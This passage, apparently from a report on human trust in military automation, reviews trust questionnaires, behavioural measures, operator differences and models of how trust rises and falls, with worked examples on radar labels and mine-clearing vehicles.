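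Scores from different questionnaires are not interchangeable. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found that Jian's questionnaire and another trust scale measure different things (*Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*). Rewording the items can also invalidate a questionnaire (*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification*, 2025). Most surveys were written to measure trust between people or trust in simple automation. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) evaluates self-report measures because of concern that such surveys miss what is particular to teams of people and autonomous agents.

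All questionnaires also depend on people answering honestly and remembering accurately. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, list the wish to give socially acceptable answers as one limit of self-report. For example, a private has a reason to rate a new drone highly if their commander has championed it.

### The Army's questionnaire for armed robots

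None of these questionnaires was written for soldiers working with lethal machines. A US Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal has been developing one for AI-enabled weapons, as part of a Pentagon effort that began in 2023. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers, ranging from a tabletop wargame to live firing. The machines included armed drones and armed four-legged robots.

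The team wrote its questions with help from an experienced major and sergeant at West Point. Soldiers compared the machine with a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier, in tasks where mistakes can be fatal, such as providing covering fire, guarding a flank and avoiding friendly fire. They gave ratings, answered true-or-false questions and briefly explained their answers.

The first version did not work well. Mezzacappa and colleagues analysed answers from three of the events and found four groups of questions. Three groups covered whether the machine followed the mission plan and functioned properly, whether it was negligent or dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust that, oddly, counted against the overall measure. They concluded that the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust, which they blamed partly on questions that were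 confusing or covered two things at once.

The sample may also have been too small to show how the questions group together. The three events involved 67 soldiers in total. The HRI Scale Database's standard is at least ten respondents per question, so 67 soldiers would be enough for only six questions. Surveying the same soldiers again doesn't increase the number of respondents.

The "battle buddy" comparison also has a weakness, because it measures preference rather than trust. A soldier might trust a drone to watch a flank and still prefer a friend to do it. Similarly, the air controllers Macdonald and Schneider studied preferred crewed aircraft, but that preference did not show how much they trusted drones.

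The team used the questionnaire and also spent a month with soldiers during force-on-force exercises, recording them with cameras and audio recorders on their uniforms. It was still analysing the recordings in 2025. One live-fire event ended when all three drones had broken. Any measure of trust in those drones needs to take this into account, because a soldier who still rated them highly would probably be overtrusting them.

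### Watching what operators do

How operators use a machine may differ from what they say about it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators on a computer exercise with four simultaneous tasks. The aviators could hand any task to automation, on their own initiative or when the system prompted them. They completed Jian's questionnaire after each five-minute trial.

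The aviators' trust scores did not predict how much they used the automation. The kind of task mattered much more. Over 68 trials, they handed over resource management in 59 and communications in only 25. They were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. They also used the automation about as much when it was 70 percent reliable as when it was 90 percent reliable.

With only 17 aviators, a correlation between their average scores and their average use would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a real link. The aviators also had little to lose if the automation failed. Still, the result is a reason for caution about McGrath and colleagues' online studies, which recorded what people said they would do without observing their behavior.

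Ratings may match behaviour better if people give them while they work. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) had 28 people, 11 of whom had served in the military, search for tornado survivors with four or eight simulated drones. The system suggested routes, some of which led through smoke or out of the search area. Every 30 seconds, participants were prompted to update a trust rating from 1 to 5 by pressing a key.

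Participants could accept suggestions unread, reject them unread or check them first. Their choice was related to their latest rating, and unread acceptance was more common at higher ratings. But they checked 81 percent of the 841 sets of suggestions and accepted only 23 sets unread, so there is little evidence about unread acceptance. The analysis also treated hundreds of responses from the same 28 people as independent, which makes the link between ratings and choices look more certain than it is.

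To interpret a record of accepted advice, researchers need to know whether the operator could check the advice. An operator who has read a route and seen that it is clear needs little trust in the machine to accept it. Hartzler and colleagues warn that overloaded operators will accept advice even when they do not trust it, because checking would mean neglecting something else.

When operators are under orders, their reliance on a system may be no measure of their trust in it. A squad told to follow the resupply vehicle will follow it whatever they think of its sensors. After the second Patriot shootdown, crews could not fire without the Air Force's authorisation, so holding fire was not evidence that they distrusted the system.

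Other behavioural measures have similar problems:

| What testers record | Usual interpretation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting advice | Trust | Overload, an order, or a check that already confirmed the advice |
| Taking over | Distrust | A rule requiring manual control, a wish to practise, or a real fault |
| Long monitoring time | Distrust | A required check, or nothing else to do |
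| Gaze away from the machine's display | Trust | An urgent task elsewhere, or a display that is hard to read |
| Keeping a distance from the machine | Distrust | Terrain, noise, or training to spread out |

Small movements, such as where pilots held their hands near the controls in Canadian flight tests, can help testers gauge trust if they know what is normal for the task. But a pilot may keep a hand near the stick out of habit or because of a safety rule, so testers need to ask the pilot why.

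Heart rate and pupil size are harder to interpret. Ranes and colleagues left such measures out of their analysis of trust because these reflect arousal, which is closer to stress. Crowell, Chhan and colleagues searched about 300 variables, including heart rate and pupil size, for signs of team trust among soldiers in a combat-vehicle simulator. About 15 of those variables would seem related to trust by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so any promising one needs to be tested again on different soldiers.

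### Two operators with the same score

Testers can learn little from even a complete record of an operator's reliance until they compare it with what the machine got right. Suppose an air defence system labels 100 radar tracks as incoming missiles. It is right about 80, and the other 20 are friendly aircraft. An operator accepts a label by firing and rejects it by holding fire.

Operator A accepts 72 of the 80 correct labels and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Operator B accepts 64 correct labels and 4 wrong ones. Both decide appropriately 80 times, A by firing 72 times and holding fire 8 times, and B by firing 64 times and holding fire 16 times. But A accepts 60 percent of the machine's wrong labels, compared with 20 percent for B, and rejects 10 percent of its correct labels, compared with 20 percent for B.

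If both operators average 5 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire, their scores don't reflect this difference. If A scored 6 and B scored 5, the scores would suggest at most that A accepts more labels, not that A's 16 extra acceptances were for eight missiles and eight friendly aircraft.

Whether A or B is the better operator therefore depends on what each kind of error costs. If *F* is the cost of firing at a friendly aircraft and *M* is the cost of letting a missile through, A's errors cost 12*F* + 8*M* and B's cost 4*F* + 16*M*. B is better if *F* is greater than *M*, and A is better if *M* is greater. The table adds a third operator, who accepts every label:

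| Operator | Missiles let through | Friendly aircraft fired at | Appropriate decisions | Total cost if *F* = 3 and *M* = 1 | Total cost if *F* = 1 and *M* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 12 | 80 | 44 | 36 |
| B | 16 | 4 | 80 | 28 | 52 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 20 |

The operator who accepts every label also makes 80 appropriate decisions, without judging anything. This is effectively what happens when Patriot runs in automatic mode and nobody intervenes. In this example, A never does the least harm of the three. Accepting every label does less harm when letting a missile through is the worse error, and B does less harm when friendly fire is worse. If *F* is more than 16 times *M*, even B does more harm than an operator who never fires.

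B is also better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. B accepts correct labels 60 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while A's gap is only 30 points. Telling A to trust the machine less would probably make A reject more labels of both kinds, so A would benefit more from learning what wrong labels look like.

These percentages are rough because they come from only 20 machine errors. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of errors an operator follows runs from about 36 to 81 percent for A and from about 6 to 44 percent for B. Researchers can learn very little about overtrust from a trial in which the machine makes two or three mistakes.

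### A protocol for a trial

An army that wants to know whether squads trust the resupply vehicle appropriately should test ordinary squads with the training they will really get, as Tate's third condition requires. Each squad should work in all four combinations of soil (dry sand or wet clay) and workload (light or heavy). Squad leaders must be free to refuse to follow the vehicle. If they will be under orders to follow it in service, testers should run separate trials under those orders.

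Squads should go through the conditions in different orders. In Hartzler and colleagues' experiment, people who received poor suggestions at the start of a mission rejected more of the good suggestions throughout the mission. If every squad began in clay, testers might mistake the effect of a bad start for a lasting distrust of the vehicle.

The vehicle also has to make enough mistakes. It misses 5 percent of mines in sand, so testers would need about 400 practice mines to see 20 misses. They could stage some misses instead, but this would make the vehicle seem less reliable than it is, and squads might learn to distrust it. Testers should therefore stage misses only in separate runs at the end and explain them to the squads afterwards.

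1. **Before the trial.** Testers establish the vehicle's detection rate in each soil and record each leader's experience and propensity to trust. They ask in private, "Out of 20 mines in wet clay, how many will it find?", and the same about sand. At its detection rates of 60 and 95 percent, the true averages are 12 and 19. A leader who answers 16 both times is close to right on average and wrong about both soils. Leaders also complete a longer questionnaire before and after training, with trust and distrust scored separately. The commander states in advance how costly a missed mine is compared with an unnecessary halt. (*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes also using surveys before a mission to help set how much autonomy robots get.)

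2. **During the trial.** Testers log every signal the vehicle gives, whether it was correct, whether the leader checked it and whether the squad followed. For each takeover, they note what the vehicle was doing at the time. At halts, leaders rate their trust and their workload with one question each. Gaze and position are worth recording if the equipment does not get in the way.

3. **After the trial.** Leaders repeat the estimates and the questionnaire, including the items on integrity and priorities. Testers then play back video of particular decisions and ask why the leader followed or refused. "I trusted it", "I had no time to check" and "I thought I had to" can all lie behind the same entry in the log.

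For each condition, testers should report separately how often leaders followed correct signals and how often they followed wrong ones, alongside the leaders' estimates and the vehicle's true detection rate. If leaders follow more wrong signals under a heavy workload while their trust ratings stay the same, the squad probably needs fewer tasks or another observer, and a lecture about overtrust is unlikely to help. Testers should repeat the trial after any software update that changes how the vehicle detects mines or chooses routes, because the squads' earlier estimates may no longer be accurate.

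## Why operators differ in how much they trust the same machine

Two squad leaders can watch the same resupply vehicle cross wet clay and trust it differently. One wants it in front on every patrol, while the other would rather search the track with a hand-held detector. Both saw the same vehicle, so its detection rate cannot explain the disagreement, which must come from the leaders themselves, the situations they face or their earlier experience.

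### Three layers of trust

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir sorted these causes into three layers in a 2015 review of research on trust in automation:

- Dispositional trust is a person's general willingness to be vulnerable to automation. One leader may arrive at the first briefing ready to follow the vehicle, while another doubts all robots.
- Situational trust is that willingness in a particular context. A leader who follows the vehicle on a daytime supply run may refuse to follow it at night, after a mine has gone off nearby.
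- Learned trust comes from past experience of the machine and from what it is doing now. A leader who saw the vehicle miss a mine last month may check every track it has cleared.

The right response to a low trust rating depends on the reason for it. A leader who doubts all robots may need to see this robot's test results. One who refuses to follow it after a mine strike may be judging the situation well, and one who has seen it fail may know something the testers do not.

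Learned trust can also spread from one machine to another. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment for the US Air Force in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some students, one drone was right only 70 percent of the time and the other three were always right. Students who had no information about accuracy gave all four drones similar trust ratings. Those who knew the accuracy rates and got feedback after each decision gave ratings that matched each drone's accuracy more closely. Two operators may therefore trust the same flawless drone differently because one of them has also been working with a faulty one.

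### Propensity to trust and the belief in perfect machines

Hoff and Bashir held that disposition matters most before people have used a machine, when they have little other information about it. Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues (2020), in *Do you still trust me?*, tested whether disposition also affects how trust changes. Forty-nine undergraduates, with an average age of 23, played an earlier version of Alarcon's money-lending game, again with either a person or a robot as the runner. The runner kept its promises for three rounds, returned less than promised in the next two, and kept its promise in the sixth.

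Students rated their trust after each round on an adapted version of Jian's questionnaire. Their ratings rose by about 0.27 points a round while the runner kept its promises, then fell by 1.06 points when it broke one. The fall was smaller among students with a higher propensity to trust, by 0.54 points for each extra point on the propensity questionnaire.

This result is fragile. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 0.03 to 1.05 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Gibson and colleagues ran 42 tests of whether personal characteristics or the type of partner affected trust or suspicion. Four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. Propensity did not significantly predict trust in the first round, when Hoff and Bashir would expect it to matter most. But the questionnaire is about trust in people, such as experts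 and salespeople, and a questionnaire about machines might better predict trust in a robot.

The evidence on other personality traits is weaker. Scores on a second questionnaire, on general trust in others, predicted nothing once the team controlled for the first. Students who called themselves suspicious trusted the runner less at the start, but the team advised caution because their answers to the suspicion questions were inconsistent with one another. Older students became more suspicious after the broken promise, but few participants were far from the average age.

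Gibson and colleagues point out that a high propensity to trust may stop people from abandoning a useful machine after one or two mistakes, but it may also keep them trusting a machine that no longer deserves it. The team left the sixth round out of its analysis because the statistical model would not work with it, so the study does not show whether the more trusting students also recovered sooner.

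Some people also believe from the start that machines are nearly perfect, which psychologists call the perfect automation schema. This belief should raise trust at first but make later failures more disappointing. A leader who thinks the vehicle never misses a mine has to give up that belief after a single miss, while one who expects it to miss one mine in twenty learns very little from the same event. The first leader's trust may collapse even though they are not an unusually distrustful person.

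Gibson and colleagues found no sign of this effect, since trust fell about as far with the robot as with the human. But their experiment was a weak test of it. They had described the robot as self-preserving, which gave students a reason to expect selfish behaviour. The robot also broke promises instead of making errors, and someone can believe that machines work perfectly without believing that they are generous.

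### Trust against self-confidence

Whether people hand a task to a machine also depends on how well they think they can do it themselves. John Lee and Neville Moray studied this in 1994 with a simulated pasteurisation plant. People tended to use the automatic controls when their trust in the automation exceeded their confidence in running the plant by hand, and to use manual control otherwise.

Under this rule, people who trust a machine equally can behave in opposite ways. For example, three squad leaders might all expect the resupply vehicle to find 70 percent of buried mines, when it actually finds 95 percent in dry sand and 60 percent in wet clay. Each leader is as good with a hand-held detector in one soil as in the other, and picks whichever method they expect to find more mines.

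| Leader | Share of mines they expect to find by hand | Share they really find | Method they choose | Mines missed per 100 in sand | Mines missed per 100 in clay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former combat engineer | 80% | 80% | By hand | 20 | 20 |
| Infantry leader | 40% | 40% | Vehicle | 5 | 40 |
| Overconfident leader | 80% | 40% | By hand | 60 | 60 |

In clay, the engineer is right to reject the vehicle and the infantry leader is right to follow it. In sand, the engineer should use the vehicle, and misses 15 more mines by searching by hand. The overconfident leader chooses badly in both soils, but a log of vehicle use would look the same for that leader and the engineer.

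The engineer needs to know how well the vehicle performs in sand, while the overconfident leader mainly needs to know how few mines they find by hand. The leader already overrates the vehicle in clay, so telling them to trust it more would worsen that error to offset their overconfidence in their own detection. Lee and Moray advised designers to make sure that operators' self-confidence matches their real abilities and that their trust matches the machine's.

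The leaders could also have the engineer search by hand in clay as well as using the vehicle. If the two methods' misses are independent, together they would miss only 8 mines in 100, but searching twice would mean more time in the open.

Testers who want to compare trust with self-confidence should measure both in the same units, such as the percentage of mines found.

### Cadets who kept their own answers

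An experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, shows why self-confidence and skill matter when interpreting behaviour. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants saw ten aircraft and had a few seconds to identify each as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

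Cadets and civilians reported almost the same trust in AI, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1, but cadets changed their answers only a little over half as often as civilians. Cadets also knew more about AI and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be the reason, although they say they cannot prove it.

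A simpler explanation for much of the difference may be that cadets had better reason than civilians to keep their own answers. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52 percent, which is barely better than guessing between two options. The suggestions in the main experiment were right only about half the time, because the researchers had randomised their accuracy. Following such suggestions makes someone who is right three times out of four less accurate, but has almost no effect on the accuracy of someone who is guessing.

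The groups also responded differently to information about the adviser, which skill does not explain as easily. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The civilian rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Paying attention to test results is a good habit for an operator if the results are true. In this experiment the description was unrelated to whether a suggestion was right, but participants could not have known that.

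The groups also differed in ways besides training. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, and a much larger share of the cadets were men.

### What officers say they would trust

Senior officers have more experience than cadets and more influence over which machines an army buys. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Paul Lushenko (2026) reports a survey experiment from October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. According to his earlier article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, nearly 100 officers took part and gave more than 800 ratings.

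Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a large war against a powerful enemy. The descriptions varied nine features at random:

- the platform (ground, air or space), the purpose, the precision and the degree of autonomy
- the number of civilian casualties, the number of friendly troops saved and the contribution to the mission
- the regulation that applied and which other country had adopted the technology

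Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the main effects before he added control variables.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian casualties | 0–2 casualties | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
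| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

A change of 0.31 is about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale, and a change of 0.11 is less than half a point. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the machine carried out strikes. Neither the platform nor the country that had adopted the technology made a significant difference, even when that country was China or Russia.

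Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect on trust, partly because the scenarios varied them so widely. They ranged from almost no casualties to a thousand or more, a much bigger difference than that between moderate and maximum precision. The officers cared whether there was oversight but showed no clear preference about who provided it. Average trust was 0.67 with international regulation and 0.66 with American regulation.

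The officers' average trust was around 0.65, on the trusting side of neutral, although Lushenko stresses their scepticism. Among the averages he discusses, only the one for the worst level of civilian casualties fell below 0.5. Some officers objected on principle, including one who wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

These effects show more about how one officer's trust varies between machines than about why two officers would disagree about the same machine. Lushenko found only limited differences by rank within the sample. Officers who believed that Congress should approve military uses of AI gave higher ratings, but the difference was significant only at the lenient 10 percent level.

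The difference was clearer between senior officers and younger people. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets at universities across the United States. They trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. Age, rank, combat experience or never having had to answer for a mistaken strike may explain this. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who has studied cadets' attitudes with Lushenko, warns against deferring to people who grew up with digital technology. He argues in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Lushenko and Adam Henschke, that they may be used to it without understanding it well.

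The survey's biggest limit is that officers faced no consequences for a wrong rating. The descriptions also stated how many people the machine would kill and save, which a commander cannot know before using it. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. It is also unclear which decisions the ratings apply to. His 2024 article used them as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield, while the 2026 paper uses them as evidence about strategic decisions. He argues that officers' attitudes carry over from one to the other, but the survey did not test this.

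Trust ratings may not predict what officers do. The trust scores of Ranes's army aviators did not predict how much they used automation. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a similar gap between the weapons officers will approve and the ones they trust, so an officer's approval of a weapon is poor evidence of trust in it. On the podcast, Lushenko attributes this gap to a belief among military leaders that AI will be decisive in war, from which officers learn to support it whatever their doubts.

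### How much personal differences matter

The robot seems to matter more to trust than the person does. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined studies published between 1996 and 2010 to measure how strongly trust correlated with features of the robot, the person and the environment. A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 means they match perfectly. The average correlation was 0.24 for features of the robot and 0.34 for its performance alone. For features of the person it was 0.09, with a confidence interval that reached zero.

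Results were similar in experiments that compared groups. Features of the robot shifted trust by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, and features of the person by −0.02. But the second figure comes from only two studies, with effects of +0.01 and −0.88, and it is hard to see how these average to −0.02. Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding that personal characteristics are unimportant, because so few studies had examined them.

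Hancock's group updated this work ten years later in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), which found significant influences on trust in all three categories, including the human one. Later papers attribute specific correlations to it. Kalluri's *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gives 0.60 for robot performance, 0.27 for people's abilities and 0.22 for their other characteristics.

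Kalluri's second-hand figures for the update are inconsistent. Kalluri describes it as covering 69 studies in one passage and 142 in another. The larger number is the sum of the counts for six categories, which would count a study more than once if it appeared in several. Kalluri also gives 0.22 as the correlation for propensity to trust, but the paper's own table lists that figure as the average for personal characteristics as a group, so it should not be treated as a measurement of propensity.

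Personal differences and past experience may explain most of the disagreement among operators of the same machine, even if their average effect on trust across studies is small and accurately measured. Experimenters can make a robot right 95 percent of the time for one group and 60 percent for another, and this large contrast makes performance appear to have a strong effect on trust. In a platoon where everyone uses the same vehicle in the same places, its performance hardly varies from one leader to the next, so it may explain little of their disagreement.

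### Select, adapt or train

If an army's operators distrust a machine, choosing more trusting people would raise average trust only slightly. If propensity to trust has a correlation of 0.22 with trust in the machine, picking the more trusting half of candidates would raise average trust by about 0.18 standard deviations. With the 2011 figure of 0.09 for personal factors, the gain would be 0.07.

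Choosing operators for high trust would also be a mistake. In Gibson and colleagues' experiment, the more trusting students kept more of their trust in a runner that was cheating them. A crew of such people might have fewer members inclined to question a false missile track like the one that led to the second Patriot shootdown. A crew of sceptics, however, might leave a good machine unused.

Screening makes more sense if it tests how well candidates judge the machine's accuracy and their own. Candidates could do the same radar task as operators A and B and estimate both. An army could then see who misjudges the machine and who misjudges their own skill, and use this to decide what each person should practise, without excluding anyone for being trusting or doubtful.

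A display could help with some of these errors by showing the operator's own record next to the machine's in the present conditions. The engineer would see that the vehicle outperforms them in sand, and the overconfident leader would see that it outperforms them everywhere. But information may not be enough, since in Shaw's experiment it brought students' trust ratings closer to the drones' real accuracy without clearly improving their decisions. Adapting displays to each person also makes handover riskier, because the two leaders may have seen different information about the same vehicle. It would be safer to show everyone the same record for the machine and personalise only the feedback on the operator.

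Training could address both trust and self-confidence. The West Point results are encouraging, but they could reflect selection rather than training, because West Point chooses its cadets and the cadets choose a military career. A better test would randomly assign half of a new class of operators to practise with feedback on their own errors and the machine's, then compare how often each half accepts correct and incorrect labels on new tracks.

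## How trust rises and falls with experience

As operators practise on radar tracks, their trust in the machine changes. They have reason to trust it more when it labels a track correctly and less when it labels one wrongly. They also get better at reading the tracks themselves, which changes how they react to the machine's successes and failures. Two operators could give the same trust rating at the end of the course even though one's trust rose all week and the other's fell.

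### First impressions

People begin to trust a machine before they have seen it do anything. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people who had only read a short document about a construction robot gave it an average trust score of 65.3. The score rose to 76.5 after the robot delivered materials and fell to 57.0 after it failed, so the failure lowered trust more than the success had raised it. The robot displayed a happy face when it succeeded, which may account for part of the increase.

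Soldiers may have no document on which to base their trust in a machine. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* discusses "swift trust", the provisional trust that members of a newly formed team need before they have worked together. People base it on things such as stereotypes, certificates and their experience of the organisation that supplied the machine. A squad might trust a new resupply vehicle because the last truck from the same depot worked well, even though that is weak evidence that the new vehicle's mine sensor works.

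First impressions can also be unfavourable. In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Ching Guo (2026) had people build block structures with a person or a humanlike robot. Those who worked with the robot trusted their partner less at the start, but their trust fell less after a mistake than it did among those whose human partner made a similar one. Trust in the robot returned to its starting level after it apologised, explained and promised to do better. That level was a guess, however, so the recovery does not show that people had judged the robot correctly.

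### Slow gain and sharp loss

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how much people's trust in an automated aid changes after each of its successes and failures. Seventy-five adults, with an average age of 23, saw a series of pictures and then took a memory test of 40 trials. In each trial, they picked which of two pictures they had seen before, received advice from the aid and gave a final answer. They then learned whether that answer was right and rated their trust from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

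| Participant's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In every comparison, failures lowered trust more than successes raised it. Lee and Moray found the same pattern in 1992 using a simulated pasteurisation plant. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, trust rose slightly while a pump worked and dropped steeply after each of its two faults. The newer experiment shows that the pattern persists when failures are common.

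How much trust changes also depends on the operator's own proficiency. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a wrong answer, but by only 1.2 when people had already been right. One piece of bad advice therefore cancelled about three pieces of good advice for people who were right and kept their answer, and about two for people who were wrong. As operators improve, they may trust an unchanged machine less because its correct advice raises their trust less. They need it less, so they have good reason to use it less, but not to think that it has become worse.

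Trust also fell more when the aid's error led people to a wrong answer than when they ignored the same error. Among people who had started with the right answer, bad advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if they followed it and 3.7 if they ignored it. Operators may therefore learn too little from near misses. If the sensor misses a mine and the resupply vehicle drives over it without setting it off, the squad should lose as much trust in the sensor as if the mine had exploded.

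### Guo and Yang's model

A simple model reproduces slow gain, sharp loss and eventual settling. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) represent an operator's trust by two running totals, *a* for good experience and *b* for bad. Expected trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

Each success adds a weight *s* to *a*, and each failure adds a weight *f* to *b*. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent first impressions. The totals define a beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each level of trust is. The curve narrows as the totals grow.

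Suppose a squad leader watches the resupply vehicle on a practice lane. Each buried mine it finds is a success and each one it misses is a failure. The leader starts with *a* = *b* = 2, and a failure counts three times as much as a success (*s* = 1 and *f* = 3). These numbers are illustrative.

| Point in the record | *a* | *b* | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first mine | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
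| After it finds ten mines | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| After it misses one | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| After it finds 18 more | 30 | 5 | 0.86 |

Trust rises by less with each find as the vehicle finds more mines. The first find raises trust by 0.10 and the tenth by only 0.01. When the vehicle then misses a mine, trust falls by 0.15, and the vehicle has to find 18 more mines before trust returns to its earlier level.

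The same failure lowers trust less when the vehicle has a longer record. If the vehicle has found 118 mines and missed six, then *a* = 120 and *b* = 20. Expected trust is again 0.86, but another miss lowers it only to 0.84. The vehicle still has to find 18 more mines to bring trust back to 0.86, because a long record also reduces the effect of each success.

A failure can lower trust more than a success raises it even when people give both equal weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, this happens whenever trust is above 0.5, because trust is then further from 0 than from 1. At 0.75, a failure lowers trust three times as much as a success raises it. Some of the difference that Yang and colleagues found may therefore be sensible updating rather than overreaction.

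The level at which trust settles is better evidence of overreaction. If the machine succeeds with probability *r*, expected trust approaches

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

If successes and failures have equal weight, this equals *r*, so trust ends up matching the machine's success rate. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the average trust ratings after 40 trials were 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6 for aids that were right 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time. If a rating of 70 means an expected success rate of 70 percent, all three ratings are too low. In that case, and if trust had stopped changing by then, a failure weighed between 1.4 and 2 times as much as a success.

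Experience alone may therefore leave an operator with too little trust. With the weights in the example, the leader's trust would settle at 0.86 in dry sand, where the vehicle finds 95 percent of mines, and at 0.33 in wet clay, where it finds 60 percent. A leader who gives missed mines extra weight because their consequences are terrible, and also demands more trust on dangerous tracks, is counting the danger twice.

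### Early and late failures

If the vehicle misses the first mine, the leader's trust falls from 0.50 to 0.29. If it then finds ten, trust rises to 0.71, the same level as if the miss had come last. In the model, an early failure lowers trust more at the time than a late one does, but its timing has no lasting effect.

This holds only if the leader keeps watching the vehicle. A leader whose trust is 0.29 may go back to a hand-held detector and never see the ten finds. Early failures can therefore permanently lower the trust of even a leader who weighs evidence fairly. In Hartzler's drone experiment, too, the effects of a bad start lasted for the whole mission. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites an earlier finding that trust falls most after a robot's first failure and less after later ones. The model gives the same pattern, since the first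 miss in the example lowers trust by 0.15 and a second would lower it by 0.11.

### Testing the model on people

Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' threat detector was right 70 to 90 percent of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model estimated each person's starting totals and weights from their first ten ratings and other people's data, then revised them every ten trials using a new rating.

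Guo and Yang's model had a typical error of 0.072 on the 0-to-1 trust scale. Lee and Moray's earlier model had an error of 0.101 and a third model 0.139, although Guo and Yang had modified both to use only the drones' record. For most participants, failures affected trust more than successes did.

Not everyone behaved as the model predicts. Four people reported almost no trust throughout, and others' trust swung up and down. Guo and Yang call those who fit the model "Bayesian decision makers", but they sorted people partly by how well the model predicted them, so the label means little more than that the model worked for these people. The model also needs regular trust ratings. With one rating every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085, and a soldier under fire is unlikely to give ratings even that often. Kalluri reports that Guo, Yang and Shi extended the approach in 2024 to teams whose members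 also learn about robots from one another.

The model leaves out several things that matter to a squad:

- It ignores the risk of the task, so a find on a practice lane counts as much as one under fire.
- It treats all failures alike, whatever caused them.
- It has no place for the operator's own skill, which affected trust in Yang and colleagues' experiment.
- It assumes that the operator learns the result of each task immediately, as on a practice lane but rarely on a real track.

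### Why the kind of failure matters

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people react differently to different robot failures. They showed 326 online participants videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss. They combined each choice with the participant's confidence to give a score from −5 (certain of the coin) to 5 (certain of the robot).

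The average score fell by 3.4 points after the arm pushed the bottle without gripping it and by 2.5 after it froze. It fell by only 0.7 after the arm smoothly threw away a stapler instead. When the arm threw away a reusable flask, the score did not fall, and 42 percent of participants thought the arm had succeeded. The evidence that the type of failure mattered was weak once the team corrected for running several tests (adjusted p = 0.068). In every case, people regained confidence in the robot after later successes.

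If soldiers react similarly, they may lose the least trust after some of the most dangerous errors. A drone that smoothly follows the wrong truck still looks competent, unlike one that loses sight of its truck. The operator therefore has to check which truck the drone is following, even when it flies well.

Repeated failures of one kind seem to reduce trust less than a mixture of different failures. In Tabatabaei and colleagues' experiment, 54 people each solved six puzzles with a robot arm that failed during three of them. Some saw the same fault each time, while others saw the arm freeze, misplace a piece and fail to grip one. Trust fell less in the first group. Guo and Yang's model would give the same prediction for both sequences.

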